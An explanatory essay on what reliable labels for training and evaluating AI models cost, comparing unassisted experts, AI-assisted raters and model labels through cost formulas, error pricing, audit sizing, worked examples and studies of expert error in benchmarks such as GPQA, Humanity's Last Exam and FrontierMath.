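# The cost of a reliable label: expert review with and without AI assistance

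## Labels, raters and the ways of combining them

A label is a recorded judgement about one item, such as "this answer is correct" or "response A is better than response B". AI developers buy labels in bulk to train and evaluate models. Some labels come from crowd workers with no special training, some from physicians, lawyers or programmers, and a growing share from AI models.

The best-known training use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the success of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow users' requests. They collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model, which stands in for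 the human raters because training needs far more judgements than anyone could buy. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and in the usual version it predicts that a rater will prefer A to B with probability

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores until these predictions match the labels as closely as possible. A wrong label pushes the scores the wrong way, and the language model then learns from those scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the method to large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They allowed for some wrong labels by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time.

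To measure a model's performance, a developer samples its answers, raters label each one right or wrong (or compare it with an answer from a person or another model), and the share of favourable labels becomes the model's score. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer in a comparison can still be wrong, only less wrong than the alternative.

### Why expert labels became expensive

Christiano and colleagues used contractors with no particular expertise as raters. The contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of very short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better clip. Each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds on average, and a whole experiment used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Labels of this kind are still cheap. Annotators for *DreamRealm* (2026), a project on models that interpret images, check whether a picture supports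 a proposed answer. They do 500 checks an hour at 0.0568 yuan each, which is less than one US cent.

Much of the work that developers now need people to judge takes a long time to read. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts in 44 occupations to compare spreadsheets, slide decks, reports and other work without telling them which came from a model. A comparison took over an hour on average. A grader's first review of a task took 109 minutes, which would cost $86 at the median US wage for the occupation. The market price was probably higher because the project recruited unusually experienced people. Each model was graded on 220 tasks, with nine comparisons per task. If every comparison took as long as a first review, grading one model would cost about $170,000 at the median wage.

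Other specialist work is similarly slow. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three engineers compared plans and code for testing AI agents and averaged 68 minutes per case. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), experienced programmers took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique of one piece of model-written code.

Hourly rates vary even more than the times do. In medicine, *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of triage advice, paid physicians $200 an hour in the United States and $125 elsewhere. *Metric Match* (2026) puts an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour, for tasks that can take several hours. *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians $4 for each pair of medical answers, which took about 30 minutes, so they earned about $8 an hour. Physicians in Bangladesh rated an answer for *BanTMedQA* (2026)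 in about a minute, for 5 taka, or roughly four US cents. Across all their work on the project, they earned somewhat more per hour than a newly hired government doctor. An expert label can therefore cost anything from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, depending on how long the item takes and where the expert lives.

Model labels are usually much cheaper than human labels. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label at $1 to more than $10, and a model's at less than one cent. The gap narrows when the human is a crowd worker and the model is a top commercial one. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost of about £0.41 for an example labelled by three crowd workers, and estimates $0.0025 to $0.36 for one labelled by a model, depending on the model. Models are also far cheaper and faster than physicians. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical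 benchmark, writing and reviewing each test case was planned to take an hour of physicians' time, while the model that graded the answers made about 7,300 judgements an hour on one graphics processor.

Paying more for a label helps only if someone is able to judge the work. Scalable oversight is the attempt to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Proposals include models that write critiques for a human judge, debates between models, and ways of splitting a hard judgement into parts that people can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such methods may be necessary because choosing better judges and giving them better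 interfaces will probably not be enough.

### Reference labels and what accuracy means

A label's accuracy is its agreement with a reference label, which is another label that people treat as true. Reference labels usually come from experts or an answer key.

This matters little for clear-cut items. For *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents, people independently labelled 732 points on scoring sheets, resolved their disagreements, and used the resulting labels as the reference. The model grader matched those labels on 96.86% of the points.

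Medical answers are harder to label. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, built reference labels for 19,000 model answers with a panel of ten physicians. For most questions, two physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise, and another physician voted if there was no majority. The physicians could see the answer from a medical flashcard on screen as guidance. Even so, the average agreement between two physicians was 0.612 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best of nine models reached 0.694 against the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.709 for a physician scored against the consensus of the others.

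Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the source of such splits in physicians' judgements about AI health answers. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Nearly every case had two graders, so when they split, one of them must contradict the reference label. At least 11% or so of single physicians' labels would therefore count as errors under any reference. Removing unusual graders would not reduce this much, because differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels. The physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on the borderline ones.

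A model can predict a typical physician's label slightly better than another physician does. On the same data, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 for matching physicians' labels, against 0.672 for the physicians themselves (on macro F1, a measure that weighs "met" and "not met" equally). This does not show that the model knows more medicine than they do, because the score measures only agreement with physicians' labels, and a rater who noticed something the whole panel had missed would score lower as a result.

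### Five protocols and one medical answer

A labelling protocol specifies who or what judges, with what help, how many times, and how several judgements are combined into one label. Small choices in the protocol can considerably change how much raters agree. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had physicians rate answers to patients' questions both as a whole and sentence by sentence. Rating by sentence raised their agreement on correctness from 0.74 to 0.90 (on Randolph's kappa, a relative of Cohen's) but lowered their agreement on relevance to the question from 0.71 to 0.32.

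Raters also differ in expertise. An expert has professional training in the subject of the item. A non-expert has none, and is typically a crowd worker or a student. The distinction is unclear in practice, and *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how researchers describe their raters, uses a middle category for people with some relevant background. Expertise also depends on the item, so a tax lawyer is a non-expert when labeling items about heart drugs.

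Suppose a patient asks a model whether two medicines are safe to take together, the model replies with several paragraphs, and the developer wants to know whether the reply is correct.

**Unassisted experts.** In unassisted review, the person sees no AI output about the item. Three physicians read the reply, consulting guidelines if they wish, and the majority decides. The physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues took about four minutes to rate a fairly short answer as a whole and nearly eight to rate it sentence by sentence. Three whole-answer ratings therefore take about twelve minutes, which cost about $5 at the $25 an hour these physicians earned and would cost $40 at the $200 an hour that some American physicians receive.

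**Assisted experts.** In assisted review, the rater sees AI help, such as a critique, a suggested label or gathered evidence. The same physicians might see a note claiming that the reply's maximum dose is too high. They check the claim, accept or reject it, and give their label. The help may let them finish sooner or catch an error they would have missed, but they may also accept a mistaken note or stop looking for other errors once they have dealt with the note.

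**Assisted non-experts.** A student with no medical training receives the critique and passages from a drug reference, then judges whether the passages support the reply. Bowman and colleagues studied a version of this called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. The non-experts may question the model freely but get no help from the experts, who only check the result at the end. Ajeya Cotra, who proposed the design, used medical advice as her example.

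**Routing by model confidence.** Routing means deciding item by item whether a model, an assisted rater or an expert gives the label. In this version, the model judges each reply first. If a measure of its confidence is above a threshold, its label stands without human review; otherwise, the reply goes to a person. A question about two common painkillers might never reach a physician, while one about a rare transplant drug would. This saves money safely only if the model is less confident on the items it is likely to get wrong, and giving it the option to abstain may not reveal its uncertainty. In the study by Philipp and colleagues, physicians abstained more often as questions got harder, but seven of the nine models abstained in at most 0.51% of their evaluations.

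**Model labels corrected by an expert sample.** The model labels every reply, say 10,000 of them, and physicians label a few hundred drawn at random. Suppose the model marks 80% of all the replies as correct, and on the sample its figure is five points higher than the physicians'. The developer then subtracts five points and reports 75%. This corrects the average, which is what a developer needs for measurement. It helps much less with training, where each label counts separately. The reply about the two medicines, for example, was probably not in the sample, and if so, it keeps the model's label.

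There is no agreement on which of these methods offers the best value. Some argue that experts should work without AI help because models repeat their mistakes, and a physician who reads the model's opinion first may adopt them. Philipp and colleagues found, for example, that four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than models from other families did. Lambert offers a rule of thumb: human labels have high noise and low bias, and model labels the reverse. Adding raters averages out noise but does not remove a bias they share. Advocates of assistance answer that people working alone already miss too much, which is why McAleese and colleagues built models to write critiques for them. Those who favour cheaper raters add that there will never be enough specialists. Advocates of automation argue that if a good model agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each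 other, another physician's opinion may add little. Sceptics reply that an average can hide rare, dangerous errors. According to Lambert, academic studies find that preference labels from models perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

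## How to compute the cost of a reliable label

One formula can price every protocol. If a label costs c, then

c = k × (m/60) × w + i + q + S/N.

Here m is the number of minutes a person spends on one rating, and k is the number of ratings per item. The loaded hourly cost, w, is what the buyer pays for an hour of a rater's time, including wages, recruiting, management and the supplier's margin. The inference cost, i, is the cost of running a model on the item, and q is the cost of quality checks per label. S is the set-up cost, which the buyer pays once, and N is the number of labels that share it. Unassisted review has no inference cost (i = 0), and a model label has no human ratings (k = 0).

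The cost c does not account for whether the label is right, so a careless protocol can look cheap. A fair comparison also has to include the cost of errors.

### Filling in each line

*Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of sentiment towards people and organisations in news articles, gives an unusually complete account of labelling costs. Its figures are assumptions, but they show where the money might go. The budget covers 10,000 labels on 7,000 articles, with annotators paid €25 an hour and experts paid €100 an hour to write guidelines, supervise and review.

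| Line | Assumption | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2.5 minutes per article | €0.73 |
| Choosing the label | 1 minute per label | €0.42 |
| Expert review | 2 minutes for 10% of labels | €0.33 |
| Set-up | 48 expert hours, 16 annotator hours | €0.52 |
| Total | | €2.00 |

Choosing the label accounts for about a fifth of the cost. Reading the article costs more, and the reading cost per label depends on how many labels each article has. One Slovenian collection in the same study has about 17 labels per document. If those documents took no longer to read, reading would cost about €0.06 per label and the total would fall to €1.33.

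The minutes per label are often guesses. *LINEAGE* (2026), a benchmark about how AI papers build on earlier ones, estimates that its labels would cost $63,200 to $208,500 in human time, and that its automatic system costs under $700 in computing. The human figure is estimated time multiplied by $10 an hour. The high estimate is more than three times the low one because the main task might take 3 minutes per paper or 10. Neither the human nor the computing figure includes set-up, repeat ratings or checking.

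An hour of work costs more than the wage. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared crowd workers with models at spotting hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. They paid raters £9 an hour, plus a third of that to the recruitment platform, so each hour cost £12. *DocHRL* (2026), a system for sorting documents, uses a loaded rate of $27 an hour, so a five-minute review costs $2.25. Some raters receive no wage. Those for *CEI* (2026), a test of whether models understand implied meaning, were students working for course credit, as were the student raters in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. Most developers would have to pay for those hours.

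The human cost is proportional to the number of ratings per item, which is easy to get wrong. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) prices human labels for about 42,000 lines of lyrics, at 120 lines an hour, A$25 an hour and three annotators per song. That comes to A$26,250, but the paper gives A$87,500, which is the price of ten ratings per line. The mistake may come from its estimate that the project would need a pool of ten annotators. Both figures are far above the A$75 or less it gives for commercial models.

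Inference can be a negligible or a substantial cost, depending on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* gives a range of $0.0025 to $0.36 per example, assuming each uses about 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The low figure is for a self-hosted model at $0.25 per million tokens, and the high one is for GPT-5.2 Pro, at $21 per million tokens read and $168 per million written. These figures are less than 1% and about two-thirds, respectively, of what the study's three crowd workers cost per example.

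Running a model locally can also cost more than using a commercially hosted one. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), two commercially hosted models labelled 64 transcripts for ¥0.08 and ¥0.66, while a smaller model running locally took about 38 hours and ¥50.61 of GPU time. Current prices may not last. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, declines to estimate the cost of model labels, partly because AI companies are selling their services at a loss.

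If several projects use the same model outputs, each project's total should include only a share of the scoring cost. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) divides that cost by the number of real uses, then adds the cost of each project's own preparation and human labels. Rerunning a simulation on the same scores does not count as another use.

Checking can take more than half as long as the original work. For *ORCA* (2026), a benchmark for translating data-science code, annotators spent about 20 minutes on a short translation and another 15 verifying it. Whole projects took an hour and a half, plus an hour to verify. The annotators earned $24 an hour, so verification raised the cost of a short task from $8 to $14 and of a project from $36 to $60. Students spent about 15 hours in all on the ratings for *CEI*, and settling their disagreements took another 8.

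Model labels need checking as well. Iris Schepers and colleagues compared GPT-4o with law students at annotating the decisions of a United Nations committee (University of Groningen Library, *Open access publication in the spotlight*, 2026). The students' work needed post-processing and expert supervision. GPT-4o was much cheaper and formatted its output more consistently, but it left things out, so it also needed human oversight.

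Set-up time matters most for small jobs. The lyrics study estimates that its mixture of human and model labelling takes 20 to 25 hours of expert work to prepare. Rating 1,000 lines three times each, at 120 lines an hour, takes 25 hours, so for a job of that size the preparation takes about as long as the labelling it is meant to reduce. The study's expected break-even point is between 1,000 and 10,000 lines.

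Finding items worth labelling may also cost money. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* considers a developer who needs 1,000 examples of a rare kind. If 1% of candidates qualify and a person spends half a minute checking each candidate, finding the examples costs about €20,800, or €21 per example, before anyone labels them. If 7.5% qualify, it costs under €2,800.

The choice of N also needs care. The same study divides its total of about €20,000 by the number of future decisions made by a classifier trained on the labels, which gives €2.00 per decision after 10,000 decisions and €0.002 after ten million. This calculation is right for someone buying a classifier, but each label still costs €2 however many decisions the classifier makes.

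### What published comparisons leave out

*Who Annotates in NLP?* examined 2,667 annotation tasks in papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers usually report how many items people labelled and how the researchers recruited them, but often omit training, pay and adjudication, so readers cannot reconstruct a full account of the costs. Reporting is especially incomplete for people who evaluate model outputs. Reference labels are another cost that is easy to miss. Testing the survey's own automatic method required reference labels for 72 annotation tasks, which took about €6,300 of staff time, or nearly €90 per task.

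The study by Hakimi and colleagues shows how much such costs can matter. Classifiers trained on about 26,000 labels from GPT-5.2 outperformed those trained on 3,800 human labels, and by the study's account the model labels cost roughly a tenth as much in total ($28 against $316). The $316 is the training set's share, by number of comments, of the $416 spent on 5,000 human-labelled comments. But the 3,800 training comments had one rater each, while the 1,200 test comments had three to six. If the $416 is split by rater time instead, the training labels cost about $165 and the test labels about $250.

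Hakimi and colleagues deliberately compare only the costs that grow with the amount of text, which is reasonable for a developer who already has a test set. On that comparison, the model costs about one-sixth as much in total as human labeling and supplies almost seven times as many labels. A developer without a test set needs one for either method, and including it brings the total to $416 for human labeling and about $280 for the model.

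### Charging for errors

Let e be the residual error, the share of labels still wrong after the protocol finishes. The simplest adjustment is the cost per correct label, c/(1−e). *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) derives it for models that solve problems. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability 1−e, independently of the others, a correct answer takes 1/(1−e) attempts on average and costs c/(1−e). The formula makes sense for code with a thorough set of tests, where a developer can discard failures and try again.

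Labels rarely come with such a test. Finding the wrong ones would require already knowing the right labels, so the errors stay in the data. Suppose a developer gets yes-or-no labels by flipping a coin. About half would be right and they would cost nothing, so the cost per correct label would be zero, lower than any paid expert's.

The formula also contains a hidden price for errors. It can be rewritten as

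c/(1−e) = c + e × c/(1−e),

which means that each wrong label is charged at c/(1−e), the cost of replacing it. An error from a cheap source therefore counts for less than the same error from an expensive one, although it does just as much damage. This favours cheap, weak models. In a pilot for *TimeStampEval* (2025), a test of how accurately models search text, GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest cost per correct answer, at $0.037. The totals imply that it got only about three answers right. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about nine right, at $0.090 each.

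The choice of denominator can change which raters look cheaper. Hartmann asked raters whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. Some were local students who had done well in linguistics classes, and others were crowd workers who said they had expertise in English.

| Cost per 100 examples | Crowd workers | Local students |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for | $40.98 | $68.75 |
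| Usable | $93.33 | $68.75 |
| Correct | $59.82 | $85.13 |

The crowd workers cost less than the students per example paid for. Hartmann then discarded the work of 23 of the 41 crowd workers, which more than doubled their cost per usable example and made the students cheaper by that measure. The crowd workers were cheaper per correct example, but that figure is their original price per example divided by the accuracy of all 41 (68.5%, against 80.8% for the students), so it doesn't account for the discarded work.

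The students' cost advantage on usable examples is doubtful. Hartmann's filter removed raters who did badly on items that required looking up the context, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. Only two of the seven students passed, but the students' cost per usable example still counts all seven. If the same filter applied to both groups, the students would cost about $241 per 100 usable examples. Few buyers would throw away half of their attentive raters' work, so neither figure is a good estimate of what usable labels cost.

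An alternative is to set an error target and find the cheapest protocol that meets it. *CrowdAgent* (2025), a system that divides labelling between models and people, compares its cost with that of fully manual labelling at the same 88.45% accuracy. This approach works well when a contract or regulator sets the target. However, it treats a protocol that beats the target as no better than one that just meets it. If nobody has set a target, the developer has to decide how much accuracy is worth paying for.

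Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put that decision into the calculation. They define an error price, λ, as the amount a user would pay to avoid one error. The expected cost of a label is then

c + λe.

Their full version also includes costs for delay and for cases where the model gives no answer. A single λ assigns the same cost to every error. If missing a dangerous answer is much worse than rejecting a safe one, each kind of error needs its own rate and cost.

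Suppose an accurate source costs c₁ with error e₁, and a cheaper source costs c₂ with a higher error e₂. They are equally good value when the error price is

λ* = (c₁ − c₂)/(e₂ − e₁).

The accurate source is cheaper overall only if the price of an error is above this break-even value, so the developer just needs to know which side of λ* the true price falls on. Zellinger and Thomson recommend trying a range of prices when λ is uncertain, because the best choice often stays the same across much of the range. On difficult mathematics problems, they found that reasoning models were worth their extra cost once an error cost more than $0.01. When they also priced waiting at $10 per minute, the break-even value rose to $10.

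Hartmann's students cost about 28 cents more per label than the crowd workers, and their error rate was 12.3 percentage points lower. Paying for the students is therefore worthwhile if a wrong label costs more than about $2.26. This threshold is rough because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant with only seven students.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants 10,000 labels and can buy them from experts working alone or from non-experts with AI help. One person rates each item, and the calculation excludes set-up costs.

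| | Unassisted expert | Assisted non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Rater time | 20 minutes at $120 an hour: $40.00 | 15 minutes at $25 an hour: $6.25 |
| Inference | none | $0.50 |
| Audit | none | $1.54 |
| Cost, c | $40.00 | $8.29 |
| Residual error, e | 4% | 10% |

The audit is how the developer learns the non-experts' error rate. Experts label a random sample of the same items, and the developer counts how often the non-experts got them wrong. Estimating an error rate e to within ±d, with 95% confidence, takes about

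n = 1.96² × e(1−e)/d²

expert labels. For an error rate of 10% and a margin of 3 points, n is 384. At $40 each, these cost $15,360, or $1.54 for each of the 10,000 labels. The example takes the expert's 4% as already known.

The cost per correct label is $41.67 for the expert and $9.21 for the assisted non-expert, but the error price is more useful for choosing between them. The expert costs $31.71 more per label and has an error rate 6 percentage points lower, so the two options cost the same at an error price of λ* = $31.71/0.06, or about $530. If a wrong label costs $100, the expert's total is $44 per label and the non-expert's is about $18. At $1,000, the totals are $80 and about $108, so the expert is cheaper.

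The expert barely meets an error target of 4%, and a single non-expert misses it. A majority vote of three non-experts costs $20.25 per label before the audit, and would be wrong 2.8% of the time if their mistakes were independent. To show that the error is below 4%, the audit must measure it to within 1.2 points. That takes about 726 expert labels and adds $2.90 per label, which brings the total to about $23, well below the $40 for an expert label.

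But raters who see the same AI help may make the same mistakes. Suppose that the help misleads all three raters on 5% of items, and that their other errors are independent. The majority is then wrong 5.8% of the time. Adding raters cannot bring the error rate below 5%, so the protocol cannot meet the target no matter how much is spent.

The audit's margin of error has a large effect on the result. With a measured error rate of 10%, plus or minus 3 points, the break-even value could be anywhere from about $350 to $1,060. Halving the margin would take four times as many expert labels and cost over $6 a label.

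Real audits can be much smaller. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) used GPT-4o to mark unsupported passages in model answers, at an estimated cost of $535, and had people check 100 random samples. The paper gives a worst-case margin of about 9.8 points. In the invented example, an audit of 100 labels would give a margin of about 6 points, so the break-even value could be anywhere from about $280 to more than $27,000. This smaller audit would save over a dollar a label, but the developer would have little idea which protocol to buy.

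Expert mistakes distort the audit too. Erol and colleagues assume that qualified experts are almost always right, but the experts in this example are wrong 4% of the time. If labels are yes-or-no and mistakes are independent, the experts would disagree with the non-experts on 13.2% of items, although the non-experts are wrong on only 10%. Paying three experts to vote on each audited item would remove most of this distortion but triple the audit cost to $4.61 a label. The break-even value would then fall to about $480.

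A random audit is still necessary with a better model. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method that combines model labels with randomly chosen human checks, aiming for 500, 1,000 or 1,500 human labels. In some simulations the model judges were biased, shared most of their errors or all failed on the same roughly 8% of items. The estimates remained statistically valid because the human checks were chosen at random. More informative model labels only reduced the number of checks needed.

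An audit of 384 labels costs the same however many labels the developer buys, so its share of the cost grows as the batch shrinks.

| Labels in the batch | Audit cost per label | Total cost per label | Audit's share | Break-even error price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.15 | $6.90 | 2% | $552 |
| 10,000 | $1.54 | $8.29 | 19% | $529 |
| 1,000 | $15.36 | $22.11 | 69% | $298 |
| 500 | $30.72 | $37.47 | 82% | $42 |

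With fewer than about 460 labels, the assisted non-expert costs more than the expert even if errors cost nothing. These figures apply when a developer wants to know how the protocol performs in general. If the developer only needs to assess the current batch, a standard correction for small populations reduces the audit to about 278 labels in a batch of 1,000 and 218 in a batch of 500. The break-even values are then roughly $370 and $260.

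A developer who labels regularly can spread the cost of one audit over several batches, but only while the model, the raters and the kind of item stay much the same. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which calculates when audits pay for themselves, similarly assumes that the model doing the checking stays much the same. It also relies on current API prices and does not fully account for mistakes in the human labels, so it presents its break-even points only as guidance.

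## The case for experts working without AI

For any protocol a developer chooses, someone has to measure how often it produces wrong labels. People who favour unassisted experts argue that nobody can measure this reliably after seeing the model's output.

Suppose a model has the same 10% error rate as the non-experts in the worked example. The experts there, working alone and making independent mistakes, would disagree with it on 13.2% of items. A developer who knows the experts' own error rate, e (4% in the example), can work back from the disagreement rate, d, to the model's error rate:

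(d − e)/(1 − 2e) = (0.132 − 0.04)/0.92 = 10%.

Now suppose the experts see the model's label first, accept half of its mistakes and make none of their own. They disagree with the model on 5% of items, so the developer concludes that the model's error rate is 5% when it is 10%. A bigger audit would produce the same wrong figure with a narrower margin of error, and the developer could not detect the problem from the labels.

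Protocols that rely mostly on models still depend on an expert being right. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a system that labels e-commerce data with models, an expert relabelled the 11.1% of items where the system's checks disagreed. This cut the estimated error from 9.5% to 2.1%, assuming the expert was always right. If the expert was wrong on a tenth of those items, the error would be 3.2%. The project had only one annotator, so it could not measure how often the expert was wrong.

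Full independence is an ideal, though. Physicians and models learn from many of the same textbooks, so an outdated recommendation can mislead both.

### Rare and serious mistakes

If one medical answer in 500 is dangerous, a protocol that marks every answer as safe would be 99.8% accurate but miss every dangerous one. The audit of 384 labels in the worked example would contain, on average, less than one dangerous answer, so it could not show how many of them a cheap protocol misses. To find 30 dangerous answers, experts would have to label about 15,000 at random, more than the whole batch of 10,000. Unless the developer can reuse the audit or has a good way of finding suspicious answers, having the experts label the whole batch would be cheaper.

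Paying for experts makes sense here only if the mistakes are serious as well as rare. The batch contains about 20 dangerous answers. If experts miss 5% of them and assisted non-experts miss 30%, the experts catch five more. At the worked example's prices, using experts costs about $317,000 more, or about $63,000 for each extra dangerous answer caught. That may be worth paying to prevent a death, but few developers would pay it to catch a mistake in a product description.

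### GPQA and the value of expertise

GPQA is the best-known evidence that non-experts cannot easily replace specialists. David Rein and colleagues published this set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry in 2023. People at PhD level in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a guide to running the test. Skilled non-experts answered only 34% correctly, according to the benchmark tracker LabIndex, even though they could search the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. If people guessed at random whenever they did not know the answer, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%.

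The gap is probably smaller in ordinary labelling. The question writers set out to write questions that people couldn't answer by searching the web, whereas raters usually check an answer instead of having to find one. The non-experts also had no AI help.

Models have since outscored the specialists on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The best model score in September 2026 was 95.45%, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, while LabIndex gives 81.3% for experts. LabIndex also cites an estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid, so the test has little room left to measure further improvement. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated".

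Suppose an expert who is right 81% of the time checks a model that is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The expert would be wrong and the model right on about 18% of questions, and the reverse would happen on about 4%, so roughly four out of five disagreements would be the expert's mistake. A single expert's label is therefore a poor reference for questions like these, even though it is independent of the model.

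### How often experts are wrong

Several audits have found high error rates in tests that experts wrote. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that developers use to compare leading models. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research lab, checked the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images, using independent specialists and one of its own AI agents for searching scientific literature. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation (Ríos, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

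The exam's organisers, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), also found problems. *Humanity's Last Exam* puts expert disagreement at 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert counts as disagreement. The original reviewers did not have to complete checks that would take more than five minutes.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*, using outside specialists, repeated attempts by several models and a final decision by their own experts. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One faulty question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. According to the official answer, if both are the same model, the second should accept the draft less than 100% of the time because of small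 numerical differences between computer operations. In theory, the correct answer is exactly 100%.

Some of the repaired questions had faults only in the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score. After the rest were corrected, models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average across the exam, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or official answer had been wrong. Part of the larger gain may come from how Zhai and colleagues found the errors. They used disagreement between the models and the official answers as a warning sign, so they were more likely to examine questions on which models had scored badly.

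These figures also exaggerate how often specialists are wrong in general, because the organisers accepted only questions that leading models failed. Questions with wrong official answers tend to pass this filter, since even a perfect model would be marked wrong on them. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have wrong official answers and that models solve 80% of the rest. The filter keeps a fifth of the questions with correct answers and nearly all of those with wrong ones, so about 21% of the finished exam has wrong answers.

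The evidence from FrontierMath, a set of problems that mathematicians wrote and reviewed for the research group Epoch AI, is harder to dismiss. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. The best models could then solve less than 2% of the problems, so they could not have helped the reviewers much. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the full set.

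The expert reviewers in 2024 probably missed most of the errors, although the set changed between the two reviews and some of the corrections may have been minor. Experts with AI help found many more errors than experts without it, which is a serious problem for the view that experts should work alone.

Models can help find mistakes even in much easier tests. Liang Yue and Eric Vance compared how 12 models answered 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that the models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 69 disputed cases. But this method cannot find a mistake that the models share with the answer key, because then there is no dispute. People who check a random sample without seeing the models' answers can find such mistakes if they know the right answers.

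Experts do much better on simple judgements. For *LongBanana* (2026), a test of image generators, reviewers marked 46,700 checklist items about generated pictures. A random audit of 5,604 labels corrected 3.34% of them, and the corrections did not change the ranking of the ten systems. Replacing experts with a model does not necessarily reduce errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined 1,047 medical calculations whose reference answers came partly from GPT-4, an older model. An automated audit flagged 26.6% as likely errors, and physicians agreed in all seven of their reviews.

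### What extra experts buy

The usual remedy for expert mistakes is to ask more experts. Suppose each rater gives a yes-or-no label that is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of three raters is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1−p),

and the majority of five with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1−p) + 10p³(1−p)².

The table uses the worked example's price of $40 per expert rating. Two more raters cost $80 per item, and dividing that by the gain in accuracy gives the cost of each extra correct label.

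| One rater | Three raters | Five raters | Cost per extra correct label, one to three | Cost per extra correct label, three to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 71.8% | 76.5% | $1,170 | $1,720 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | $830 | $1,740 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | $1,110 | $4,120 |
| 96% | 99.5% | 99.9% | $2,260 | $19,660 |

If a wrong label costs $1,000, moving from one rater to three is worthwhile only in the 80% row. With less accurate raters, the majority is still wrong too often, and more accurate raters make few mistakes for the others to correct.

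Asking a third expert only when the first two disagree gives the same result as three votes and costs less. Philipp and colleagues' physician panel worked much like this. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time disagree on 18% of items, so a label needs 2.18 ratings on average instead of three. That lowers the cost of an extra correct label from $1,110 to about $660.

Voting helps less when experts make the same mistakes, which is likely if they learned from the same teachers and guidelines. Suppose three raters are each right 90% of the time, but a shared false belief misleads all of them on 5% of items. Their majority vote is then right 94.2% of the time instead of 97.2%, the same drop that misleading AI help causes in the worked example. Moving from three raters to five then costs about $12,600 per extra correct label.

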